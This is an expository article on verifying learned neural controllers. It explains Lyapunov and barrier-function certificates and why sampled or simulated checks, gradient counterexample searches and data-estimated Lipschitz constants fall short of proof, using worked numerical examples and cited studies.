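# Proven certificates and measured surrogates in verifying learned controllers

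## Learned controllers and the functions meant to certify them

A controller is a rule that turns the measured condition of a physical system into an action on it. Examples include a thermostat and the program that keeps a drone level. Engineers traditionally derived such rules by hand from equations of motion, but they increasingly train neural networks to act as controllers, either by trial and error or by imitating an expert. A trained controller often performs very well in tests, but tests don't show what it will do from untried starting points. Researchers therefore often train a second function alongside the controller to show that the controlled system settles where it should or stays out of danger. The second function shows this only if it satisfies a particular inequality at every state in a region, not just at the states someone has checked.

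### State, controller and closed loop

The state x of a system is a list of numbers that, together with the action u, determines what happens next. For a pendulum with a motor at its pivot, the state is the angle and angular velocity, and the action is the torque. In discrete time, where time advances in steps, a model F gives the next state as F(x, u). A controller π picks the action from the state, u = π(x). Substituting the controller into the model gives the closed loop, f(x) = F(x, π(x)), so any claim about f is about that particular controller acting on that particular model. Each state in the closed loop determines the next, and a trajectory is the sequence x, f(x), f(f(x)) and so on.

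### Lyapunov functions and slack

Suppose the target is a state x* at which the closed loop rests, so that f(x*) = x*. A Lyapunov function V assigns a number to each state, rather like an energy. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, give the discrete-time conditions in their usual form:

- V(x*) = 0;
- V(x) > 0 at every other state;
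- V(f(x)) < V(x) at every state other than x*.

The slack at a state x is the amount by which the last condition holds there, s(x) = V(x) − V(f(x)). In continuous time, where f gives a velocity instead of the next state, the slack is the rate at which V falls, s(x) = −∇V(x)·f(x). The condition is that s(x) > 0 for every x other than x*, and a state with negative slack is a counterexample. The slack is zero at the target and close to zero nearby, so in practice people allow a small tolerance there or exclude a tiny ball around the target.

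A sublevel set of V contains all the states with V(x) ≤ β for a given number β. If this set is closed and bounded, V and f are continuous, and the inequality holds throughout the set, then a trajectory that starts in the set can never leave, because V only falls along it. Control theorists call such a set forward invariant. The inequality therefore implies stability, because small sublevel sets keep trajectories that start near the target near it.

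V falls along the trajectory and cannot drop below zero, so it approaches some limit c. If c were positive, V would always stay between c and β. Over the states where V lies in that range, the slack has a smallest value m, which is positive because the slack is continuous and positive at each of them. V would then fall by at least m at every step and eventually become negative, which is impossible. So c is zero and the state approaches x*.

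The argument works only if the inequality holds at every state the trajectory might visit, and those states are not known in advance. A single exception can invalidate it. If f(x′) = x′ at one other state x′, the slack there is zero, and a system that starts at x′ stays there. Random sampling would almost certainly miss x′.

### Region of attraction

A one-dimensional example shows the range of states over which a Lyapunov function can prove convergence. Let the model be F(x, u) = x − x³/2 + u and the controller u = −1.5x, which gives the closed loop f(x) = −(x + x³)/2. The controller overcorrects, so each step lands on the other side of zero. Try V(x) = x². From x = 0.5 the next state is −0.3125, V falls from 0.25 to about 0.098, and the slack is about 0.152. From x = 1.2 the next state is −1.464 and the slack is about −0.70. At x = 1 the slack is zero and the system alternates between 1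 and −1 forever. A trajectory converges to zero exactly when it starts strictly between −1 and 1. That interval is the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the closed loop converges to the target.

Suppose the inequality has been proved only for states from −0.3 to 0.9. The slack is positive at every state in that interval except zero. Yet a system that starts at 0.9 moves to about −0.81, which is outside the checked interval. It comes back in this example, but another system might not. The proof does support convergence from the largest sublevel set that fits inside the interval, here the states from −0.3 to 0.3. Edwards, Peruffo and Abate (2023), in *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models*, build this into their definition, which requires the starting states of interest to lie inside a sublevel set of V and the Lyapunov conditions to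 hold throughout that set. Without such a set, a Lyapunov function proves only that some region of attraction exists, not how large it is.

A counterexample rules out the function but not necessarily the controller. Consider a closed loop with two state variables that sends (x₁, x₂) to (0.5x₁ + 2x₂, 0.5x₂). Every trajectory converges to the origin, but with V = x₁² + x₂², the step from (0, 1) to (2, 0.5) raises V from 1 to 4.25, a slack of −3.25. If V is replaced by x₁² + 8x₂², it decreases at every step from any state other than the origin. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) note in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that, for safety too, failure to find a valid function permits no conclusion about the system.

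### Barrier functions

A stable system can still pass through unsafe states on its way to the target. In *Neural Certificates for Safe Control Policies*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2020) trained a pendulum controller together with a Lyapunov-like function but no barrier function. In simulation, the pendulum reached its goal but crossed a ring of states they had marked as unsafe. For a cart balancing a pole, all five simulated trajectories headed for the goal, but four entered the unsafe set. When they also trained a barrier function, the simulated trajectories of both systems avoided the unsafe states.

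A barrier function B separates the states where the system may start from the states it must avoid. A simple discrete-time version has these conditions:

- B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state;
- B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state;
- B(f(x)) ≤ B(x) at every state.

A trajectory starts with B at or below zero and no step can raise B, so the trajectory never reaches a state where B is positive. The set where B(x) ≤ 0 is therefore forward invariant, and it contains no unsafe state. The slack is again the drop over one step, s(x) = B(x) − B(f(x)), but here it only needs to be nonnegative.

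Weaker conditions also suffice. Jin and colleagues let B rise while it is below zero, within a limit that tightens as B approaches zero. Edwards and colleagues, working in continuous time, require B to decrease only at states where B(x) = 0, since a continuous path must cross that boundary to leave the region inside it. A discrete-time system can jump over the boundary, so the states inside must be checked too. Each variant's condition must still hold at every state in some set, though the set differs between variants.

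### Barrier functions for noisy systems

Wind, friction and sensor errors make the next state partly random, and a promise that the system will never leave the safe set is then often out of reach. The stochastic version of a barrier function bounds the probability of leaving. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, state it for a copy of the system that freezes at the moment it exits the safe set. Freezing does not alter whether the system ever leaves, and it makes the last of the following conditions trivial outside the safe set:

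- B(x) ≥ 0 at every state;
- B(x) ≥ 1 at every state outside the safe set;
- from every state x, the expected value of B at the next state is at most B(x).

If all three hold, the probability that a system starting at x₀ stays safe forever is at least 1 − B(x₀).

For the proof, suppose B(x₀) = 0.03 and divide B along the trajectory by 0.03. The ratio starts at 1, is never negative and does not rise in expectation, so it is a nonnegative supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, such a process has probability at most α of ever reaching 1/α. Leaving the safe set would push B to 1 or more, and the ratio to 1/0.03 or more, so the probability of ever leaving is at most 0.03. *Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Dynamic Systems via Stochastic Barrier Functions* (2022) points out that the conditions are static, yet they yield a probability for the system's evolution over time without simulation.

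The third condition is hard to satisfy. *Verification and Control for Finite-Time Safety of Stochastic Systems via Barrier Functions* (2019) cites a result that no supermartingale exists on a bounded set where the noise does not vanish. (A constant B satisfies the conditions, but it must be at least 1, so the resulting probability bound is uninformative.) The usual remedy is to let B rise by a small amount, at most b per step in expectation, and to consider only a finite time. The same kind of argument then bounds the probability of leaving within N steps by B(x₀) + bN. With B(x₀) = 0.01, b = 0.0001 and 500 steps, the bound is 0.06.

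The conclusion is now a probability, but it still requires that, from every state, the expected value does not rise, or rises by at most b.

### Training a candidate

Lyapunov's theory dates from 1892, but finding a Lyapunov function has always been difficult. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022), in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, describe the older options. One is to design the function by hand, which takes intuition and luck. The other is to search among polynomials by convex optimisation, which works only for polynomial dynamics and scales poorly. They date the first proposal to use a neural network to 1994, and one of the first practical implementations to 2018.

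The usual recipe is simple. Draw N states x₁, …, x_N from the region, compute the slack at each, and adjust the weights of the network to reduce a loss such as

(1/N) Σ max(0, −s(xᵢ)),

which charges for negative slack and ignores the rest. Similar terms penalise violations of the other conditions. If the controller is being trained too, its weights enter through f, and the same loss shapes both networks. Some conditions come free with the right design. Jin and colleagues set V(x) = φ(x)ᵀφ(x), with φ a network, and this can never be negative. The architectures in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) guarantee that V is zero at the target and positive elsewhere, leaving fewer conditions to verify. The decrease condition is usually the hard one, because it involves the model, the controller and V all at once.

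Even a large sample can cover the state space sparsely. Dawson and colleagues used 10,000 training states for a pendulum and 100,000 for a satellite keeping its distance from another. The satellite problem has six state variables, so a grid with just seven points along each axis would contain more states than their sample.

The people who developed these methods knew that a low loss does not prove that the Lyapunov conditions hold. In *Neural Lyapunov Control* (2020, first presented in 2019), Chang, Roohi and Gao defined a "Lyapunov risk", the average violation over a distribution of states, and trained on its estimate from samples. They also wrote that violation "can not just be estimated" and that the conditions need a full guarantee over all states. An average cannot provide that guarantee, because a violation of size 1 on a thousandth of the region adds only 0.001 to it.

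Jin and colleagues drew the same conclusion about their own loss, writing that "we must perform a verification step". Their loss is weaker than Chang's. As printed, it averages the condition's values over the samples and then discards a negative result, so negative values at some states can cancel a violation at another. For example, if a quantity that should be at most zero is −3 at one sampled state and +1 at another, the average is −1 and the loss is zero, although the second state violates the condition. Chang and colleagues discard negative values before averaging, so their loss is zero only if no sampled state violates the condition.

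Later surveys repeat the warning. Dawson and colleagues call zero loss at the samples "only statistical evidence of validity". In *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) explain that a trained function may fail its conditions either because the chosen family of networks contains no valid function or because the loss does not enforce the conditions across the whole state space.

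A trained function is a *candidate* until somebody proves that its inequality holds at every state of a stated region, for a stated model. It then becomes a *certificate*. Many authors, including Jin and colleagues and Cao and colleagues, use "certificate" more loosely for the trained network itself, and some defend that usage.

### The learner and the verifier

Chang and colleagues combined training and proof in a loop. A learner adjusts the controller and the candidate by gradient descent on the sampled loss. A verifier, which they call a falsifier, then tries to prove the inequality over the whole region or find a counterexample. Any counterexample goes into the training set and the learner starts again. The loop ends when the verifier reports that no counterexample exists. The result is a certificate provided that the verifier is sound, meaning it never reports a false statement as proven.

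A single counterexample per round gives the learner little information, and finding each one takes a lot of computation. Edwards and colleagues therefore sample random points around each counterexample, follow the gradient from it towards worse violations, and give the learner all the resulting points. The loop is still not guaranteed to finish. On their benchmarks, with two to eight state variables, success rates ranged from 50 to 100 percent.

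Some methods save time during training by replacing the verifier with a faster search for counterexamples. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves a state in the direction that worsens the violation while keeping it inside the region. The search is good at supplying training data, but it can miss a counterexample, so the function is still only a candidate when the search finds none.

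When a proof isn't feasible, randomly drawn test states may still support a statistical bound with a stated confidence. A confidence of 99 percent means that at most 1 percent of the possible random draws would make the procedure give a false bound. That probability concerns the random choice of test states, whereas the 1 − B(x₀) of a stochastic barrier function concerns noise in the system itself.

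## Sampled slack: what a measured margin shows

The simplest evidence for a candidate is a record of how it did at some tested states. An engineer draws states x₁, …, x_N from the region, computes the slack at each one and reports the smallest value, which is the sampled slack. The true slack is the smallest value of s(x) over the whole region. (For a Lyapunov function the region leaves out the small ball around the target, where the slack falls to zero.)

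The sampled slack is the minimum over the tested states, all of which lie in the region, so it is never smaller than the true slack, which is the minimum over the whole region. Any error therefore makes the candidate look better than it is. A negative sampled slack proves that the true slack is negative, because the state that produced it is a counterexample, but the true slack may still be negative when the sampled slack is positive.

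The sampled slack can be far from the true slack, as in the one-dimensional closed loop f(x) = −(x + x³)/2 with V(x) = x². On the region from 0.1 to 1.05, the slacks at the test states 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 are about 0.007, 0.063, 0.152, 0.218 and 0.147, so the sampled slack is 0.007. The true slack is −0.116, at x = 1.05. The sampled value comes from the state nearest the target and mostly reflects the size of the excluded ball. It does not measure the slack at the far end of the region, where the candidate fails.

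Adding test states can lower the sampled slack but never raise it. If the slack is continuous and the sampling reaches every part of the region, the sampled value approaches the true one, but the sampled value alone does not determine how large the remaining gap is. Bounding that gap requires extra information, such as a Lipschitz constant for the slack.

### Testing on the training states

The sampled slack overstates the true margin even more when it is measured at the training states, because training adjusts the weights to make the slack at those states positive.

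When the loss is the average violation, a short proof shows that the training loss understates the true loss on average. Let L(V) be the average violation of a candidate V over the whole region, L̂(V) its average over a random sample, and V̂ the candidate with the lowest L̂, which training picks. Then L̂(V̂) ≤ L̂(V) for any fixed V, and the mean of L̂(V) over repeated random samples is L(V). So the mean of L̂(V̂) is at most the lowest L of any candidate, and L(V̂) is at least that large. Measuring the average violation on fresh test states removes this bias. Fresh states also remove the extra optimism that training adds to the sampled slack, but the slack can still be too high because it is a minimum over only some of the region.

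Choosing between candidates by their test scores can bring the bias back. In *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026) took controllers already trained by trial and error to turn or move a rigid body to a goal. They learned a Lyapunov function for each and looked for the largest sublevel set on which its conditions hold. Their procedure makes up to seven versions of a function, scores each with a quick test on fresh states and keeps the highest scorer. On one closed loop with six state variables, the region's share of the starting states was between 53.5 and 64.8 percent in the quick tests. A more thorough test on new states gave 47.3 percent for the version kept and 47.5 percent for the version before any refinement. Some of the drop comes from the thorough test's harder search for violations, and some probably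 comes from picking the highest of seven optimistic scores.

### How small a violation random sampling can miss

Fresh random states can still miss a small violation, and the odds get worse quickly as state variables are added. Suppose the region is the six-dimensional cube [−1, 1]⁶ and the slack is negative only inside a ball of radius 0.1. A six-dimensional ball of radius r has volume π³r⁶/6, here about 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, and the cube has volume 2⁶ = 64. The ball therefore fills a fraction p ≈ 8.1 × 10⁻⁸ of the cube. A million independent uniform samples all miss it with probability

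(1 − p)^1,000,000 ≈ e^(−0.081) ≈ 0.92.

Suppose samples are drawn uniformly from a six-dimensional cube of side 2. It takes about 37 million of them for a 95 percent chance that at least one lands in a given ball of radius 0.1 inside the cube. With 100,000, the number Dawson and colleagues used to train on their six-variable satellite, the chance that all of them miss is 0.99. In two dimensions, nearly 8,000 of a million samples would land in a disc of that radius. In twelve dimensions, the ball fills about 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ of the cube, and a 95 percent chance of a hit takes about 9 × 10¹⁵ samples.

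Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) encountered a real set of this kind in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. Their design cannot avoid small violations right beside the target, so they exclude a small sublevel set around it. To estimate how much of the region they were excluding, they drew 50 million random states. On their three systems with six state variables, none of these states fell in the excluded set.

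A violation that fills so little of the region can still matter, because volume is a poor guide to how often the system visits a place. A working controller sends every trajectory into a tiny neighbourhood of the goal, which uniform sampling hardly ever tests. In the six-variable problems that Tariq and colleagues studied, a uniformly drawn state falls within 0.1 of the goal with probability 2 × 10⁻⁹. They therefore drew half of their training states by a different rule, which makes every distance from the goal equally likely.

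A sample with no violations supports a useful bound on the fraction of the region that violates the inequality, but that bound does not limit the worst slack there.

### A fault on a set with no area

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, give an example in which no number of random states would help. It involves a control barrier function, which makes no claim about a particular controller. The claim is that at every state on the boundary of a set, some action keeps the system from leaving. They write the function as b, with b ≥ 0 inside the set, the opposite sign to the barrier function B described earlier. The system has two state variables and an action u that can be any real number:

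- dx₁/dt = x₁ + u
- dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂

The safe states form a disc of radius 3. The candidate is b(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, so the set b ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners at (±1, 0) and (0, ±1), well inside the disc. A small neural network can represent this b exactly.

Away from the two axes, b is differentiable and u can always raise it. Where x₁ and x₂ are both positive, db/dt = −u − 5x₂, so any u of −5x₂ or lower keeps b from falling. Where x₁ is negative and x₂ positive, db/dt = u + 2x₁ − 5x₂, so any large enough positive u works. The same holds in the lower half of the diamond. The axes have no area, so a randomly drawn state lands on them with probability zero, and a random test of any size will find no counterexample.

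At the corner (0, 1), however, x₂ rises at rate 5 whatever the action, because u does not appear in its equation. x₁ moves at rate u, and moving it in either direction increases |x₁|. So b falls at rate 5 + |u|, which is still 5 at the best choice, u = 0. Just to the right of the corner the action has to be about −5 or lower, and just to the left about +5 or higher, so no single action satisfies both conditions.

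The problem extends well beyond the corner. Inside the diamond x₁ is at most 1, so once x₂ exceeds 1/5 it keeps growing under any action. From (0, 0.3), x₂ reaches 1 and the system leaves the diamond within about 0.42 units of time. Likewise, once x₂ is below −1/5, it keeps falling until the system leaves. Together these states make up 64 percent of the diamond. If x₂ exceeds 0.6, the system must eventually leave the disc as well, because x₁ can never be large enough inside the disc to make x₂ decrease. A random test of the inequality passes with probability one, even though the system must leave the diamond from most states in it.

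This can happen because, near the top of the diamond, the actions that satisfy the condition on either side of the vertical axis push x₁ towards zero. This drives the state onto the axis, where no action satisfies the condition. Random sampling misses the failure because it never tests points on the axis.

The condition can hold at a corner. At (1, 0), the action u = −3 makes x₁ fall at rate 2 and |x₂| rise at rate 1, so b increases. Random sampling misses the fault at (0, 1) only because the action has no limit. If |u| were limited to 4, the condition would fail along stretches of the boundary near the top, and a random sample of boundary states would soon include a counterexample. Zhang and colleagues address faults at corners by checking the places where the network's linear pieces meet as separate cases.

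### Following the slack downhill

Random sampling wastes what each test reveals about its surroundings. If the slack at a state is small and gets smaller to the left, the next place to look is further left. The gradient-based counterexample search mentioned earlier does this systematically. Starting from a batch of random states, it repeatedly replaces each state x by

Π(x − κ∇s(x)),

where κ is a step size and Π moves a state that has left the region back to the nearest point inside it. After a fixed number of steps, any state with negative slack is a counterexample. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) describes this method and two alternatives. One trains a second network to turn random noise into counterexamples. The other, particle swarm optimisation, moves a population of states around using the worst points its members have found.

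The gain can be very large. Suppose that in the six-dimensional example the slack slopes down towards the violating ball from every state within distance 1 of its centre. A search that starts anywhere in this larger ball then leads to a counterexample. The larger ball has a million times the volume of the violating ball and fills 8 percent of the cube, so the probability that 100 random starts all miss it is about 0.0002.

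But the method depends on the slope leading to the right place. In the one-dimensional example the slack rises from x = 0.1 to about x = 0.73 and then falls. A search that starts above 0.73 moves right and finds the violation at 1.05. One that starts below 0.73 moves left, stops at 0.1 and reports a positive slack, and about two thirds of the region lies on that side. Li and colleagues guard against this pull towards the target by maximising

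min(−s(x), V(x) − c′, c − V(x)),

which is positive only at a state where V fails to decrease and lies between the levels c′ and c. A state in the excluded set around the target can't score well, however small its slack. In the diamond example a gradient search does no better than random sampling. Off the axes an unlimited action can make db/dt as large as one likes, so there is no slope to follow.

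Tariq and colleagues measured how much a gradient search adds to a large random sample. For each of 94 closed loops, they tested 1.2 million random states and took the largest sublevel set that contained none of the violations they found. Then they ran a gradient search inside that set, with 32,768 starts in each round, and shrank the set whenever a violation turned up. On 59 of the 94 loops, the search found violations that the random sample had missed.

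Each search continued until a full round found no violations. Repeating the searches from new starting points found further violations on 26 loops, though the region shrank by more than one percentage point on only two of these. For one loop, a later search with a different setting found two violations at the edge of the tested range that both earlier searches had missed, so more may remain undetected.

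That is a good reason to use gradient search before a proof rather than instead of one. *Learning Neural Controllers with Optimality and Stability Guarantees Using Input-Output Dissipativity* (2025) does this by running a formal solver periodically. Descriptions of the field sometimes blur the difference between search and proof. *PolarNet* (2026), for example, calls a Lyapunov function valid when no counterexample can be found, which is correct only if a sound verifier has ruled counterexamples out.

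### Simulated trajectories test the system

In a third kind of test, the tester simulates the closed loop from random starting states and counts how many reach the target, without checking the inequality. Li and colleagues compared this test with gradient search and formal proof on the same trained networks.

Their training has two stages. The first trains a controller and a candidate V together, so that a sublevel set of V roughly matches the region of attraction. The second uses gradients to search for counterexamples and trains on them. To find out what the second stage contributes, they also trained networks with the first stage only. They used five random seeds per method. The systems included a cart balancing a pole, with four state variables, and a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) restricted to a vertical plane, with six. The share of runs that passed each test was as follows:

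| System | Training | Trajectories | Gradient search | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Cart and pole | Both stages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Planar quadrotor | First stage only | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Planar quadrotor | Both stages | 100% | 100% | none given |

After the first stage, all the simulated trajectories converged, but every candidate was invalid. Both can be true because V can rise temporarily along a path that still reaches the target. On a quadrotor with the full twelve state variables, violations remained even after the second stage. More than a million simulated trajectories from inside the sublevel set converged, yet longer gradient searches with more restarts often still found counterexamples.

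As in the earlier two-variable example, an invalid candidate does not mean that the system is unstable or unsafe. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) gives a nonlinear example that can be solved by hand: dx₁/dt = −x₁ + x₁x₂ and dx₂/dt = −x₂. The second variable decays exponentially, and once it drops below 1 the first variable shrinks too, so every trajectory converges to the origin. The verifier divided the state space into sixteen pieces, and a small candidate network still violated the Lyapunov conditions in ten of them. The system is awkward to certify because V has to fall throughout, even while x₁ is growing. If x₂ starts at 10, x₁ grows about 800-fold before it begins to shrink.

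A counterexample may also apply only when a barrier function is paired with a particular controller. Zhang and colleagues trained a control barrier function for a simulated aircraft avoiding a tree trunk. When they paired it with a particular steering rule, a solver rejected it because the rule made b fall at a rate of 1.30 at one state. With no steering, b would have risen slightly at that state. The function passed their own check, which tests whether some permitted action works.

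Even when every simulation converges, an invalid candidate does not guarantee that untested starts will converge or that trajectories will stay in the region. Tariq and colleagues rotated the axes along which the actuators push, as a mounting error might, and tested the regions computed for the original systems on the altered ones. In 21 of 32 cases, the original region failed the Lyapunov conditions at sampled states, although every simulated start inside it still converged. In a more detailed simulation of an underwater vehicle, with the axes rotated by 40 degrees, one trajectory left the original region, while none of 200 left the region recomputed for the altered system.

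Simulated trajectories are also only a sample, so they can miss failures. One controller in the same study turns a body about a single axis and has a second resting state 2.70 radians from the goal, inside the tested range. Of the 200,000 random starts, all those within that range still converged.

The ranking of the three tests depends on what the tester wants to find. Gradient search is best for finding faults in the candidate. Its starting points are already a random sample, so if the tester checks the slack there too, it finds everything that sampling the same states would find, and usually more, though each start takes more computation. Random sampling ranks second and trajectory simulation last, because a run that converges doesn't test V unless the tester also computes V along the trajectory. The order changes for faults in the system. A trajectory that diverges or enters an unsafe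 state shows that the controller fails in simulation from that start, which a violation of the inequality can't show by itself. In the diamond example, both tests of the inequality find nothing, but simulation from most starting states would have exposed the problem at once.

### Training on a sampled margin

A sampled margin can also serve as a training signal, in which case it matters only whether it leads to something provable. Gursoy and Mansard (2026), in *Sparse Sum-of-Squares Layers for Certified Learning*, compared it with a proven margin in this role. Their proofs use the fact that a polynomial equal to a sum of squares is never negative. A solver searches for such a form and returns a proven lower bound. They trained some networks on the gradient of this bound and others on a "sampled surrogate", which checks the inequality only at finitely many points.

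The clearest difference between training on samples and training on the proven bound appeared in a design task that involved no controller. A network had to propose designs whose proven bound beat a baseline by at least 0.005. Gursoy and Mansard trained on problems of sizes 24 and 48 and tested on sizes up to 160. At size 160, designs from networks trained on samples missed the requirement in 12 of 30 cases, and designs from networks trained on the proven bound missed it in none. The sample-trained networks' designs beat the baseline by more on average, 0.0205 against 0.0114. But their worst design fell 0.0062 below the baseline, while the worst design from the bound-trained networks beat it by 0.0056.

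The sampled method's 12 misses, against 0 for the proven bound, are weaker evidence of a difference than they appear. The 30 cases for each method are six problems in each of five training runs, and the 12 misses are all six problems in two of those runs. If both methods were equally reliable and two of the ten runs had to fail, both failures would be sampled runs with probability 0.22. A third method, which also trained on the proven bound but estimated its gradient by changing the inputs slightly and solving again, missed in 6 of 30 cases, all in one run. So the way the gradient is computed may matter as much as whether the margin is sampled or proven. The proven bound is also conservative, so a design whose bound misses the requirement might still meet it.

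In the control experiments, which used one, two and three coupled pendulums, every controller trained on samples later passed a proof of its decrease condition. For the single pendulum, the proven margin averaged 0.0234, against 0.0274 for controllers trained on the proven margin itself. Training on the grid of sampled states helped there, since only one in five controllers trained on neither the samples nor the proven margin passed the same proof. With two or three pendulums, even those controllers passed every time, so these tests were too easy to separate the methods.

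## When finitely many states can support a claim about all of them

Test results can bound the slack at untested states only if there is a limit on how fast the slack changes from one state to another. The usual limit is a Lipschitz constant, a number L such that the slacks at any two states differ by at most L times the distance between the states. A slack of 0.05 at a tested state then rules out negative slack anywhere within distance 0.05/L of it. Enough tested states with positive slack can together rule out negative slack across the whole region.

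### The covering argument

Suppose that every state in the region lies within distance d of a tested one, and let m be the sampled slack. Take any state x and a tested state xᵢ within distance d of it. Then

s(x) ≥ s(xᵢ) − L‖x − xᵢ‖ ≥ m − Ld.

The true slack is therefore at least m − Ld. If m ≥ Ld, the slack is nonnegative at every state, which is enough for a barrier function. A Lyapunov function requires m > Ld. The argument is deterministic, and the function is a certificate if L and d are correct.

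If the true slack is positive, the argument always succeeds with enough test states. The sampled slack is never smaller than the true slack, so any d up to the true slack divided by L is small enough. If the test fails on a particular grid, either the function is invalid or the grid is too coarse.

In *Sampling-based verification of Lyapunov's inequality for piecewise continuous nonlinear systems*, Bobiti and Lazar (2016) prove a more general version in which each tested state has its own constant and covers a box of its own size. They also allow for systems whose dynamics jump, as when a controller switches rules at a boundary. In one of their examples, V three steps later is about 0.51 if the system starts just above a boundary and 0.04 if it starts just below, so a test on the boundary needs about 0.47 of extra slack.

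As printed, the theorem adds this allowance only when the tested state lies exactly on the boundary, but a state beside the boundary also needs it if its box crosses the boundary. Suppose the slack is 0.1 everywhere to the left of zero and −1 everywhere to the right. The slack tested at −0.01 is then 0.1, and without the allowance, a box around that state that crosses zero would seem to clear states on both sides, including those where the slack is −1. This problem does not arise when the slack changes continuously.

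### How many test states it takes

Suppose the sampled slack is 0.05 and L is 10. Then d can be at most 0.005, so neighbouring grid points can be up to 0.01 apart, and the interval from −1 to 1 needs 200 points. A square with sides of that length needs 200² = 40,000 points, and a six-dimensional cube needs 200⁶ = 6.4 × 10¹³. A computer that tests a million states per second would take 0.04 seconds to test the square and about two years to test the cube.

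These counts are based on measuring the distance between two states as their largest difference in any one coordinate. With ordinary straight-line distance, the corners of a grid cell are farther from its centre, so the grid must be finer. *Sample Efficient Certification of Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (Mulagaleti and Del Prete, 2025) gives the required spacing in n dimensions as 2d/√n. In six dimensions that means 490 points per axis and 1.4 × 10¹⁶ in total. L and d must use the same kind of distance.

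If the tester knows only L and every test returns exactly 0.05, at least 6.4 × 10¹³ tests are needed, however the test states are chosen. Each test rules out violations in a cube of side 0.01, so with fewer tests the cubes cannot cover the region, and some state x₀ is more than 0.005 from every tested state. A slack that equals 0.05 everywhere except in a dip around x₀, with sides of slope 10, would match every test result and still be negative at x₀. Choosing each test based on earlier results doesn't help, because the results are all the same. Fewer tests can be enough only if the slack is larger or changes more slowly at some states.

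### Why the Lipschitz constant needs its own proof

Someone who knows the model, the controller and the candidate can derive L from their formulas. If V has Lipschitz constant L_V and the closed loop f has constant L_f, then s(x) = V(x) − V(f(x)) has constant at most L_V(1 + L_f). For a neural network with the common activation functions, whose slope never exceeds 1, L_V is at most the product of the largest factors by which each layer can stretch a distance. This product is often much too large, since it assumes that every layer stretches the same direction as far as it can. Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, note that upper bounds for networks can also take a lot of computation. An overestimate of L is safe but requires more grid points. Doubling L multiplies their number by 2ⁿ in n dimensions, or 64 in six.

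When the system is a black box, people often estimate L from data instead. The simplest estimate is the steepest slope between any two tested states. It can never exceed the true L, so any error is optimistic, as with the sampled slack.

The two errors also tend to occur together, because tests that miss the violation also miss the steep slope that would have revealed it. Suppose the slack on [−1, 1] is 0.05 except in a notch 0.002 wide, halfway between two grid points, where it drops to −0.05. All 200 tests return 0.05, and every measured slope is zero. The true constant is 100, but even a tester who cautiously assumed L = 10 would conclude that the slack is never negative.

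More elaborate estimates do not remove the difficulty. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a common one, due to Wood and Zhang. Their method draws many batches of pairs of data points, records the steepest slope in each batch, and fits a distribution with a finite upper limit to those maxima, using the fitted limit as the estimate of L. This estimate can exceed every measured slope, but in the notch example the steepest slope in every batch would still be zero. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) notes that estimating the constant from random evaluations gets harder as the dimension grows, for any function.

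Despite its title, *A Proof of the Convergence a Lipschitz Upper Confidence Bound* (2026) constructs a lower confidence bound, on the grounds that data cannot give an upper bound until every point has been sampled. It suggests using the lower bound as an estimate and relaxing its confidence level so that it exceeds the true constant more often. That may give a good estimate, but the covering argument needs an upper bound.

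Some published guarantees ignore this difference. *Learning Control Barrier Functions with Deterministic Safety Guarantees* (2025) assumes that L is known and calls the assumption reasonable because many methods estimate L from data. The theorem is sound for a valid L, but an estimate does not satisfy its assumption. *Data-Driven Safety Certificates of Infinite Networks with Unknown Models and Interconnection Topologies* (2025) claims a "correctness guarantee" for barrier functions whose safety margin uses constants estimated from data. With an estimated L, the bound m − Ld is another measured surrogate, and the function remains a candidate barrier function.

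Estimating as little as possible from data helps. *Data-Driven Incremental GAS Certificate of Nonlinear Homogeneous Networks* (2025) needs four Lipschitz constants, derives three analytically and estimates only the fourth, for the unknown dynamics, from data. The paper acknowledges that this estimate converges to the true value only as the amount of data goes to infinity. Physics can sometimes supply the missing bound, for example when a motor's maximum force is known.

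### Placing the test states unevenly

The closed loop f(x) = −(x + x³)/2 with V(x) = x² needs far fewer test points when they are spaced unevenly. On the region from 0.1 to 0.9, the slope of the slack never exceeds 1, so L = 1 is a proven constant. The slack is smallest near 0.1, at about 0.007, and an even grid fine enough for that end takes 46 points. But the slack at 0.78 is 0.21, so one test there covers everything from 0.57 to 0.9. Seven points, at 0.103, 0.121, 0.148, 0.19, 0.267, 0.444 and 0.78, cover the region if each one covers as much as its own slack allows.

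Local constants reduce the number of tests to three. The slope is at most 0.29 between 0.1 and 0.2, and at most 0.47 between 0.2 and 0.5. With these constants, tests at 0.15, 0.35 and 0.7 prove the inequality on the whole region.

Hsieh, Waga and Suenaga (2025), in *Certifying Lyapunov Stability of Black-Box Nonlinear Systems via Counterexample Guided Synthesis*, automate this for continuous-time systems that they can run but whose equations they don't know. They assume a valid Lipschitz constant L for the unknown velocity f. Since they do know V, they can compute its gradient at every state. A measurement of f at a state x̄ then gives a lower bound on the slack at any other state x:

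s(x) ≥ −∇V(x)·f(x̄) − L‖∇V(x)‖‖x − x̄‖.

Their program joins the sampled states into triangles, or the equivalent shapes in higher dimensions. A solver then searches each triangle for a state at which none of the corner samples gives a positive bound. If it finds one, the program measures f there. If the slack there is negative, the learner proposes a new candidate. Otherwise the triangle was too large for its corner samples to cover, and the program splits it at the new sample, so samples accumulate where the proof is hard.

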